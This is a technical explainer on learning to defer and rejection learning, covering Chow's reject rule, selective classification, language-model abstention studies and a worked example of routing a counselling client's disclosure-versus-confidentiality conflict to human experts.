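# Learning to Defer and Rejection Learning: How Models Hand Decisions to Humans, and Whether They Can Route Moral Conflicts

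## What does it mean for a model to hand a case to a human?

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods for training models to decide some cases and hand the rest to a human. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name in *Predict Responsibly*. They extended an older technique, rejection learning, which lets a model decline a case for a fixed penalty and ignores during training what happens to the case next. In practice, someone such as a judge or doctor usually takes over the case. That person may know things the model does not, or may be inconsistent or biased against some of the people being judged or treated. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed training the model as part of a larger system that includes the human, and measuring the errors of the whole system.

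This arrangement is fairly common outside the laboratory. On large online platforms, software removes posts that obviously break the rules, and moderators look at the rest. Hospitals could similarly use a model to read straightforward chest X-rays and leave the others to a radiologist.

### The pipeline and its parts

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, described the process in a form that much later work has adopted. A case arrives, and *x* stands for everything the model can see of it. A function called the rejector, *r*, takes *x* and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, a second function, the classifier *h*, picks an answer from a fixed list, and that answer is final. If it outputs 1, the case goes to the expert, whose answer *m* is final instead:

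final answer = *h*(*x*) if *r*(*x*) = 0, and *m* if *r*(*x*) = 1.

The rejector can be as simple as a threshold on the classifier's confidence, or it can be a separately trained model. The "expert" is whoever or whatever receives the case, such as a specialist, a crowd worker or another program, and may answer incorrectly.

The expert often has information that the model lacks. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, gives the example of a dermatologist who screens skin lesions for melanoma. The model has only a photograph, while the dermatologist also has the patient's clinical data and what she has learned from years of practice. Papers usually write this extra information as *z*. The rejector has to choose without seeing *z* and before the expert has answered, so it has to predict how the expert will do. The training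 procedure treats the expert as fixed, so it cannot improve her, and it learns about her only from her past answers.

Those past answers are part of the training data. Each training example is a triple (*x*, *y*, *m*): a case, its reference label, and the expert's answer. For the dermatologist, a triple might hold a photograph, the laboratory's finding on the tissue, and her verdict at the time. The system has all three during training but only *x* once it is in use. Cases and reference labels are enough to train a classifier and estimate where it goes wrong, but the system needs the expert's answers to learn where the expert goes wrong. A hospital that kept photographs and laboratory findings but threw away the doctors' verdicts could therefore train a model to decline cases but not, in this sense, to defer them.

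The reference label *y* is the answer that training and evaluation treat as correct. Most papers call it the "ground truth", which can make it sound firmer than it is. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) uses four datasets that often appear in research on deferral. In one, thirty people classified each image of a galaxy as smooth or not smooth, and the label is the majority's view. In another, three people judged whether each tweet was hate speech, merely offensive, or neither, and the label is again the majority's view. An annotator in the minority is wrong by definition, however good her reasons were, which is more troubling for hate speech than for galaxies.

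Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides. At 90% coverage, about one case in ten goes to a human. Operators often choose a target coverage based on how much human time they can pay for, then set the rejector's threshold to meet it. Pesenti and colleagues call the deferred cases the rejection set. This set is normally not a random sample of all cases, because the rejector selects it.

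### Advising and auditing

People who hear that a system "keeps a human in the loop" may picture something other than deferral, and two arrangements are especially easy to confuse with it.

In the first, the model advises and a human decides every case. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, studied a version of this in which people sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent. For each email, a learned policy chooses whether to show the person a model's predicted label, with a limit on how often it can. The policy controls what information the person sees, whereas a rejector controls who decides the case. Giacchetta and colleagues want to know how much seeing the advice reduces a person's expected error, so they compare the same population with and without it, while a deferral system compares the person with the model.

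In the second arrangement, which Punzi and colleagues call human oversight, the model makes a prediction first, and a human overseer accepts it or replaces it with her own. Mozannar and Sontag describe this as the reverse of their deferral setting, in which a learned rejector decides whether the model answers at all. The overseer also sees the model's answer while forming her view, whereas the expert in the basic deferral pipeline starts with only the case.

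People are too slow to audit every prediction, which Punzi and colleagues give as a reason for letting the machine call the human in. But with deferral at 90% coverage, no human looks at nine cases in ten before the answer is final, and if the rejector wrongly keeps a case, the pipeline has no later step at which anyone would notice. An organisation can add audits, and a sensible one probably would, but how much they help depends on whether the decision can be undone. A moderator can restore a post that software removed by mistake, but once a counselling service has told the police what a client said, it can't take that back.

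### Conflicts between moral rules

In the cases so far, everyone agrees on the question and the difficulty is finding the answer. A moral-rule conflict, in which two accepted moral rules both apply but require incompatible actions, is hard in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* opens with an example from Plato's *Republic*. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend, and the friend, no longer in his right mind, asks for it back. People ought to return what they borrow and to protect others from harm, but here the man can't do both.

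*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) turns the idea of conflicting obligations into a test that a program can run. The program finds which available actions comply with each obligation in the current situation, and two obligations conflict if no action complies with both. In the paper's example, an artificial agent must not push anyone off a bridge and must also rescue people who have fallen into the water. In some positions, no move satisfies both obligations.

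This test applies to a particular situation, not to the rules in general, since a person can usually return what he borrowed without harming anyone. It also depends on which actions are available, so a new option can remove a conflict. If Plato's borrower could give the weapon to the friend's doctor, and the friend agreed, there might be no conflict.

Moral-rule conflicts can be easy or hard to resolve. Most readers think Plato's case has a clear answer, because preventing harm outweighs returning property on demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "genuine dilemma" for cases where neither requirement overrides the other, and philosophers disagree about whether any such cases exist. The term "moral-rule conflict" covers both easy and hard cases, and assumes only that each rule has some weight of its own, as W. D. Ross thought duties do. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow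 AI Alignment* (2025) uses Ross's example of a promise that someone can keep only by failing to avert a serious accident. The promise still counts for something even when the accident counts for more. Ross also denied that we can rank the rules and always follow the higher one, since a trivial harm may matter less than an important promise. If Ross is right, someone has to look at the particular case, and deferral methods might help determine who that should be.

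### The counselling service

Suppose a counselling service runs an online assistant that clients can write to between sessions. Late one evening, a client writes that he has been thinking about hurting his brother, and mentions when his brother gets home from work. He then says he would never really do it and is telling the assistant because he can't tell anyone else. He refuses to let the service pass any of it on. The assistant has two possible answers: *disclose*, which means alerting someone outside the service who could protect the brother, or *withhold*.

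Both rules in the example come from real professional guidance. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) is the UK's largest professional organisation for counsellors. Its *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026), in force since 1 November 2026, commits members to keep what clients share confidential, but also to share information if they believe that people are at risk of immediate serious harm, in line with the law and their own policies. The client's refusal is essential to the example because the framework allows disclosure with consent. If he agreed, the service could protect the brother without breaching confidentiality.

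BACP's *Managing confidentiality* (2023), a legal guide for members, distinguishes disclosures required by a statute or court order from those a counsellor may choose to make in the public interest. The example is discretionary because no court has ordered disclosure, and we assume throughout that no statute requires the service to report the message. The decision therefore still depends on judging how serious and immediate the danger is, and how much harm a breach of trust would do, including the chance that this client or the next one stops talking to anybody.

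Something similar may already have happened with a general-purpose chatbot. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a Florida arrest report which says that safety systems for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, flagged a user's alleged threats against a sheriff's office. Humans then reviewed the case, and the police became involved afterward. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the user now faces a second-degree felony charge. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK published its article. If the arrest report is accurate, software sorted the conversations and humans reviewed the case before it reached the police, roughly as in the example here.

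The assistant at the counselling service can decide by itself or pass the conversation to one of three people. The duty counsellor has talked with this client before and may be able to tell a dark mood from a plan. The privacy officer knows what the service promised its clients and what the law permits. The safeguarding lead, whose job is to protect people at risk, has handled earlier threats and knows whom to call. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), an earlier version of the survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, points out that when there are several people to choose from, the rejector must decide *to whom* a case goes as well as *when* to defer. A rejector that decides both is a router. Here it would have four outputs, one for the assistant and one for each person.

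This example has two complications. First, passing the conversation to a colleague already lets one more person read it. The example assumes that the client knew and accepted this when he signed up, and the BACP framework requires members to make clients aware of foreseeable limits to confidentiality, including digital tools that may monitor or collect data. Second, the same framework requires members to be able to show that they have not deferred or outsourced their decision-making to AI tools. Counsellors bound by it could hardly let the assistant decide this case alone, so for them the assistant's coverage on disclosure decisions would have to be zero. The choice of *which person* should receive the case would remain, and the example keeps the assistant as a fourth option to show the general method.

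To route the client's message well, the system needs an estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. Suppose seven in ten past conversations that looked like this one to the assistant had the reference label *disclose*. The class probability of *disclose*, written η, is then 0.7, so an answer of *disclose* has a 70% chance of matching the label.

It needs a corresponding number for each of the three people. If the safeguarding lead's answer matched the reference label in eight out of ten similar conversations, her expert correctness probability, written α, is 0.8. This value depends on which conversations count as similar. The assistant can't see how well the duty counsellor knows this client, so unless someone records and supplies that fact, the counsellor's α will average over clients she has known for years and clients she has never met.

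It also needs a definition of "right". Both numbers measure agreement with the reference label, and somebody at the service had to decide what that label would be. If the privacy officer wrote the labels while reviewing old cases, the privacy officer's α will probably be close to 1, and the router will learn to send conflicts to the privacy officer. If the labels record what a panel of clients would have wanted, or whether anyone was hurt, the same three people giving the same answers could be ranked differently. The BACP framework warns its members that in their work "there is often not a 'right' or 'wrong' answer", but the training triple still includes a label for the right answer.

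## When should a model decline to decide?

Rejection learning began with machines that read characters. When a smudged character could be a 3 or an 8, passing it to a clerk may be better than risking a misreading. C. K. Chow worked on this choice in a 1957 paper. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) set out the best rejection rule and related a system's error rate to the share of cases it rejects. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that both papers assume the ideal case in which all the relevant probabilities are known.

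### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection *c*. For a case *x*, write η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) for the probability that the answer *y* matches the reference label. A model that answers *y* is wrong with probability 1 − η<sub>y</sub>(*x*), so that is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable one, with an expected cost of

1 − max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*).

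A rejection costs *c* whatever the label turns out to be. The model should therefore reject when 1 − max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) is greater than *c*, or, rearranged:

reject *x* if max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) < 1 − *c*.

At a probability of 1 − *c*, answering and rejecting have the same expected loss. No other rule has a lower expected loss overall, because this one minimizes it in every case. The rule only matters if *c* is fairly low. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model has no reason to reject once *c* reaches 0.5, as Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) note in *Learning with Rejection*.

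Suppose a hospital decides that one misread X-ray is as bad as paying for five reviews by a radiologist. If an error counts as a loss of 1, a review counts as 0.2, so *c* = 0.2 and the model should answer only when its best answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. At 90%, the expected loss from answering is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 for a review, so the model should answer. At 75%, the expected loss is 0.25, so the radiologist should look. The exact probability matters only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with the same *c*, where the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96 because both are above 0.8.

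*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule in a form that allows some errors to be worse than others. The model rejects when the expected loss from answering is at least *c*, the loss from rejecting. Suppose the counselling service assigns a loss of 1 to wrongly withholding, 0.5 to wrongly disclosing and 0.2 to a review. If *disclose* has a probability of 0.7, the expected loss from giving that answer is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the assistant answers. If *withhold* has a probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the assistant rejects. The probability is 0.7 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the losses the service chose. Somebody there would have to defend the view that a needless breach of confidence is half as bad as a missed danger.

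### What overconfidence costs

The derivation uses true probabilities, but a real model has only estimates. Suppose the hospital's model is overconfident by 0.1, so that it reports 0.85 for X-rays it gets right 75% of the time. The hospital sets the threshold at 0.8, but a reported 0.8 is really 0.7, so the model answers cases between 0.7 and 0.8 that it should have passed on.

If a case's true probability is 0.75, answering it produces 0.25 of an error on average, while rejecting it counts as 0.2 of an error. Answering therefore loses the hospital 0.05 of an error, or a quarter of a review. Over a thousand such cases, the hospital saves 1,000 reviews but gets 250 misread X-rays, which it counts as equal to 1,250 reviews. The loss per case is largest just above a true probability of 0.7, where it approaches 0.1 of an error. Cases above 0.8 lose nothing because the model should answer them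 anyway.

The hospital can easily correct overconfidence this regular by raising the threshold to 0.9. Correction is harder when a model is overconfident about pneumonia and underconfident about fractures. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

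### Fixing the risk or the coverage instead

Chow's rule also needs a value for *c*, which people often can't supply. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of trying to quantify how bad it is to switch off a car's autopilot compared with leaving it on. It is at least as hard to say how many human reviews would be justified to prevent one breach of confidence.

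El-Yaniv and Wiener use "selective classification" for any classification with a reject option. They judge a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases. An operator can cap the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions of the problem.

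Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, proved that fixing a target risk leads to the same optimal strategies as Chow's approach of fixing a penalty for rejection. Franc and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, extended the result to fixed coverage. In all three versions, the best system rejects the most uncertain cases, choosing at random among cases tied at the cut-off if necessary. A service that requires an error rate of at most 2% has therefore set a penalty for sending a case to review, even if nobody calculates it. The target risk differs from the threshold because the threshold applies to the least certain case the model still answers, while the risk is an average over all the answered cases, most of which may be much safer.

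A risk-coverage curve shows the whole trade-off. Papers usually put coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical one, although El-Yaniv and Wiener draw it the other way round. At the right-hand end, the model answers every case, so the curve's height is its ordinary error rate. Further left, the model rejects more cases, starting with those it is least confident about, and the curve should fall. If it stays flat, rejecting by confidence works no better than rejecting at random, which would also leave the error rate unchanged. When two systems' curves cross, neither is better at every coverage level, so the choice depends on how many cases the humans can take.

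Geifman and El-Yaniv gave a method for finding a point on the curve with a guarantee attached. It starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score and a fresh set of labelled cases. The method sorts these cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. From the number of errors above that threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one, until it has narrowed the search to a single value. Because each attempt is another chance to be misled by luck, the method demands more certainty from each bound than from the final result. Geifman and El-Yaniv set the permitted chance of failure at one in a thousand and tested the method on three collections of photographs:

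| Collection | Coverage with a 2% error target | Coverage with a 5% error target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 25.9% | 48.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered everything, and rejecting roughly one image in seven brought the error on the rest below 2%. On CIFAR-100, meeting the same target left the network answering about one image in five. Current networks would do better than these older ones, but in general a model has to reject more inputs to meet a strict error target on a harder task, sometimes most of them.

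The method needs only a good ranking of cases from more to less certain, because the labelled cases set the threshold. A model that overstates every probability by 0.1 would get the same coverage as a perfectly calibrated one. But the guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also applies only to the average error rate, so a system with 2% error overall could make most of its errors on one group of patients.

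El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could never be wrong about a case it answers. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that some classifier in the set under consideration gets every case right. The system can then keep all the classifiers that fit the training data and answer only when they agree. One of them must be the perfect classifier, so a unanimous answer is always correct. For a finite set of classifiers, the share of rejected cases shrinks towards zero as training data accumulate. For an infinite set, the system may have to reject every case, as in an example El-Yaniv and Wiener give with linear classifiers. Labels that come from a majority vote among people who disagree don't meet the no-noise assumption.

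### Should the rejector be a separate function?

So far the rejector has been a threshold on the classifier's confidence. Cortes and colleagues argued that this is too restrictive when the classifier comes from a limited family, such as linear functions. In their example, cases lie along a line, and the best linear classifier puts its boundary at a point θ. Its confidence grows with distance from θ, so a confidence threshold can only reject a band of cases centred on θ. But the cases that should be rejected are all those to the left of some other point. The classifier is most confident about some of these cases, the ones far to the left, so no threshold rejects the right set.

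Cortes and colleagues therefore trained a classifier and a separate rejector together, and compared them with an established confidence-based method on seven small datasets. With *c* = 0.25, the new method had a significantly lower average loss on five of them. On a dataset for detecting skin in images, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. When they adjusted the older method to reject the same share of skin cases, it still got 13.5% of the remaining ones wrong, against 3.0% for the new method, so the gain didn't come just from rejecting more. On a liver-disease dataset, however, the new method rejected 98% of cases, and its loss was 0.248, about the same as the 0.25 it would have had if it had rejected everything.

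All of these datasets had two classes. In *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) tried to extend the approach to more classes and ran into a problem with the training loss. The true loss is very hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0, *c* and 1, so training minimises a smooth surrogate. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if minimising it over all possible functions gives Chow's rule.

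Chow's rule looks only at the largest probability. With two classes that number settles everything, since a largest probability of 0.8 leaves 0.2 for the other class. With three classes, the remaining 0.2 could all belong to one rival or be split between two. Chow's rule treats these cases alike, but a separately trained rejector generally doesn't, because the surrogate's minimum depends on all the probabilities. Ni and colleagues worked out what this means for surrogates built from exponential functions. Two constants, α and β, control the rejector, and for *K* classes their ratio β/α has to equal both

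(*K* − 2) + 2√((*K* − 1)(1 − *c*)/*c*)  and  2√((1 − *c*)/*c*).

With two classes and *c* = 0.2, both expressions equal 4. With three classes, the first rises to about 6.7 and the second stays at 4, so no ratio works. One choice makes the system accept too many cases, and the other makes it reject too many.

Their experiments mostly support this. On artificial data with eight classes and *c* = 0.4, the setting prone to accepting rejected no cases, while the setting prone to rejecting rejected 28.8%. An ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy (the standard loss for neural networks) and then given a confidence threshold, rejected 17.3% and came closest to the lowest possible cost. The pattern was less clear at *c* = 0.2, where the setting meant to over-reject rejected fewer cases than the ordinary classifier. On a ten-class dataset about yeast proteins, the separate rejectors rejected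 every test case at all three values of *c* in the published table.

Ni and colleagues also proved that the cross-entropy method is Bayes consistent, and the operator can change *c* without retraining. They did not prove that separate rejectors must fail. They left open whether some other surrogate might work, and a year later Mozannar and Sontag published the first consistent multiclass loss for deferral. Their result also does not refute the argument of Cortes and colleagues, which concerns classifiers too simple to represent the true probabilities, because Bayes consistency assumes the classifier can represent them.

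### Language models that abstain

A language model can decline to answer by replying that it does not know. Many tests score that reply zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better policy. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating in the prompt that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining *t*. Under this rule, a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*, which is Chow's rule with *t* = 1 − *c*.

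Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such a rule, using twelve versions of four small open models and short factual questions. The models responded strongly to an explicit option to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the stricter threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. A model that followed the rule with fixed beliefs would never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one, yet one version did this on up to 40% of questions.

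One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate their chances of being right. Moon tested this by stating the probability in the prompt, but the models still averaged only 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. In two of the model families, the model's own estimate affected its decisions about as much as the stated probability did, so the test does not fully rule out this explanation. Larger models may do better. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as *t* rose, although when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four still scored worse than a system that never answers.

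Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Moon trained one model at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tried others. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered the most. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to over 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. The same training method worked better on a second model, in a single run. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, with several reward designs. None gave a consistent improvement over three runs. They point out that training compares several sampled replies to the same question, so if all of them are answers, a higher penalty lowers every score equally and the model learns nothing about abstaining from the comparison.

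Both studies had more success when something outside the model made the decision. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each answer was right, and released only the answers whose probability passed the threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, replacing a filter based on the model's own confidence with this selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

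Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why such comparisons have to hold coverage fixed. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right looks more careful than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second model might also get 99% right on the 5% it is most confident about. At equal coverage, the researchers compared a model trained to abstain with reinforcement learning against the original model plus a filter that samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. Among the withheld answers, 84.3% were wrong for the trained model and 84.6% for the filter, so the trained model was no better at spotting wrong answers. It still made fewer errors overall because training had improved its answers.

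Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter afterwards. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, this approach had an error rate 1.5 points lower than the strongest abstention training they tested, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead was narrow and came from the one reasoning model in the study. The filter's clearer advantage is that an operator can adjust its threshold at any time, whereas retraining the abstaining model with different rewards shifted its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. External filters don't always do better, though. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a particular penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high.

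External thresholds also transfer poorly. When Terven and colleagues applied their selector to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without recalibrating it, the selector beat the older filter but scored slightly worse than never answering. Moon found that the result depends on which dataset is used for calibration. A threshold calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, let too many answers through and at 0.75 did worse than never answering. A threshold calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was overcautious but still useful at 0.5. The hospital had the same overconfidence problem, and the size of the error is unknown until someone labels cases from the new source. A grader can look up the answers to these factual questions, but a counselling service that moved its assistant from adult clients to teenagers would have to recalibrate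 it against labels that are much harder to get.

### Who takes the case?

At a review cost of 0.2 and with errors equally bad, Chow's rule has the assistant reject the message from the client who talked about hurting his brother, because the assistant's confidence of 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.8. The result is the same whether the reviewer is the safeguarding lead, who got eight in ten similar conversations right, or a temp who does little better than chance, because the constant *c* covers the cost of asking and the rule doesn't consider what the reviewer will answer. With the temp, the service would pay for a review and probably get a worse decision than the assistant's own.

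Cortes and colleagues write the cost of rejection as *c*(*x*), which can vary from case to case, so in principle a service could set it higher where the reviewer is weak. But the service would first need to know where the reviewer is weak, and that requires a record of the reviewer's past answers, which rejection learning doesn't use.

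## What changes when the human can also be wrong?

Learning to defer uses the expert's track record. Madras and colleagues took the usual objective for rejection learning and replaced the constant penalty *c* with the loss from the expert's answer, so the system is penalized for deferring only when the expert gets the case wrong. In their example, a model that does badly on melanomas without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even worse at spotting them.

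### The system loss and the best rule

Madras and colleagues wrote their objective with a logarithmic loss, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Mozannar and Sontag also gave a version that simply counts errors:

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*} ].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over cases, labels and expert answers. Because *r*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms counts for each case. *L* is therefore the error rate of the final answers, whether the model or the expert gave them.

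To find the rule with the lowest loss, we can take one *x* at a time. As in Chow's rule, the classifier's best answer is wrong with probability 1 − max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*). If the expert answers, the system will be wrong with probability 1 − α(*x*), where α(*x*) is the probability that *m* = *y* given *x*. Deferring is at least as good as answering when the second number is no larger than the first, so the rule is:

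defer *x* if α(*x*) ≥ max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*).

This rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule does better when all the probabilities are known. It resembles Chow's rule, but replaces the fixed threshold 1 − *c* with α(*x*), which can differ from case to case. When the two sides are equal, either choice is equally good, and Mozannar and Sontag defer by convention.

The expert's time also costs something, even when she is right. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, write this consultation fee as δ, and note that most research on deferral sets it to zero. With a fee, deferring has an expected loss of 1 − α(*x*) + δ, so the rule becomes:

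defer *x* if α(*x*) − δ ≥ max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*).

The fee covers only consulting the human, whereas *c* in Chow's rule has to cover the whole review, including the reviewer's mistakes. This difference can reverse a decision. At the counselling service, the assistant is 70% sure about the client's message, and the safeguarding lead is right in 80% of similar cases. If errors are equally bad and the fee for consulting her is 0.2 of an error, deferring has an expected loss of 0.4 (the 0.2 fee plus her 0.2 chance of error), against 0.3 for answering. The assistant should therefore answer, although it rejected the case under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2. Deferring to her makes sense only if the fee is 0.1 or less.

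Fees can also differ from person to person. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's fee to her expected loss and lets the system buy extra information for her before she decides. For example, the service might pay someone to pull the client's file for the duty counsellor. Buying the information is worthwhile exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than it costs.

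### Rejection learning as a special case

Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to rejection learning when the expert's loss is constant. Suppose her loss is *e* on every case. The total loss from deferring is then always *e* + δ, so setting rejection learning's fixed penalty *c* to *e* + δ makes the two objectives identical. In the simplest case, the expert is never wrong, so *e* = 0 and *c* is just δ, the penalty for deferring. If the loss counts errors, a slightly weaker condition is enough. The expert's *probability* of error must be the same for every *x*, because the expected loss depends on nothing else about her.

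A fixed threshold therefore depends on an assumption about the human. A threshold of 0.8, or *c* = 0.2, is right for a perfect reviewer who costs 0.2 to consult. It is also right for a reviewer who is correct 80% of the time on every kind of case and costs nothing to consult, or one who is correct 90% of the time on every kind of case and costs 0.1. It is not right in general for a reviewer who is good at some cases and bad at others, which probably describes most people.

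Suppose reviews are free and the threshold stays at 0.8, and consider two kinds of case:

| Model is right | Human is right | What the 0.8 threshold does | Better choice | Extra errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | Passes the case to the human | Model answers | 50 |
| 85% | 95% | Lets the model answer | Human answers | 100 |

The threshold gives the wrong result for both kinds of case, and moving it can't fix both mistakes. It would have to be 0.65 or lower for the model to keep the first kind, and above 0.85 for the model to hand the second kind to the human. A threshold can only hand over the cases where the model is less confident, but here the model should keep those and hand over the ones where it is more confident.

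The simpler of Madras and colleagues' two designs put thresholds on the classifier's score, so it could not adapt to a simulated expert who was unreliable on one group of people. For that expert, they used a rejector that also took *x* as an input.

### What the human has to know

The optimal rule compares α with the largest η, and there is a simple condition under which α can never be the larger of the two. Suppose that, among cases that look identical to the model, the expert's answer and the reference label are statistically independent. Knowing her answer then says nothing more about the label. Write μ<sub>y</sub>(*x*) for the probability that she gives the answer *y*. She is right when her answer and the label are both *y*, for any *y*, so:

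α(*x*) = Σ<sub>y</sub> μ<sub>y</sub>(*x*) η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) ≤ max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*) · Σ<sub>y</sub> μ<sub>y</sub>(*x*) = max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>(*x*).

The first step multiplies the two probabilities, which independence allows. The second replaces every η with the largest one, and the last uses that the μs add up to 1. In other words, α is a weighted average of the ηs, so it can't be larger than the largest η.

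If the label is *disclose* with probability 0.7, an independent expert who says *disclose* seven times in ten will match it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she always says *disclose*, she will match it with probability 0.7, which is the best she can do and the same as an ideal classifier.

So deferral can improve on an ideal classifier only if the human knows something about the label that the model can't see. The standard theory allows for this. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) notes that an expert with extra knowledge could outperform even the Bayes-optimal classifier. At the counselling service, the duty counsellor's history with the client might provide such knowledge.

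But her knowledge of the client gives her an advantage over the classifier only if it helps her predict the label. Suppose the service got its labels from a reviewer who had read only the transcripts. What the counsellor remembers about the client can't help her predict those labels, so she can't match them more often than an ideal classifier reading the same transcripts. She could get a low α even if she is right about the client.

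Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned the independence condition into a statistical test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They pair cases with the same or nearly the same *x*, randomly swap the expert's answers within pairs, and check whether the errors increase. If the expert has no information beyond *x*, swapping should reduce the errors about as often as it increases them.

They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. Hospitals have a standard risk score for these patients, based on nine facts about each one. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. The doctors evidently knew something the score didn't include. It might have been whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

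Extra information is necessary but not sufficient. The doctors' decisions matched what the patients turned out to need only 55% of the time, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. If all errors are equally bad, a system that had to use either the doctors or the score for every patient should use the score. But the doctors plainly did not treat all errors as equally bad. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed to be in hospital, while the above-7 rule would have admitted only 73% of them. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have caught 97% of these patients with an accuracy of 66%, so the score looks competitive on either measure.

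Choosing between the model and the human also throws information away. Pugnana and colleagues show this with an example in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four labels is right. The model has one fact (say, something about the patient's vital signs) and the human has the other (something the patient said). Each can rule out two labels and has to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. If the human guesses at random, no rejector can get the system above 50%, because it can only choose whose guess to use, even though someone with both facts would be right every time.

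The proposed remedy is to ask the human what she knows and give that information to a second model, which then decides. This can make better use of what the human and the first model know, but it returns the final decision to a machine. A counselling service whose members must not outsource their decisions would have to do the reverse and give the model's information to the counsellor.

### Why deferral can still help a weak model

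The independence result compares the human with an *ideal* classifier. Real classifiers often fall short because they are too simple to represent the right answer or have seen too few examples to learn it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal rule for a classifier that is already fixed, which is to defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee. With errors counted equally, this means deferring when the probability that the classifier's *actual* answer is right is at most α − δ. That probability may be well below the largest η.

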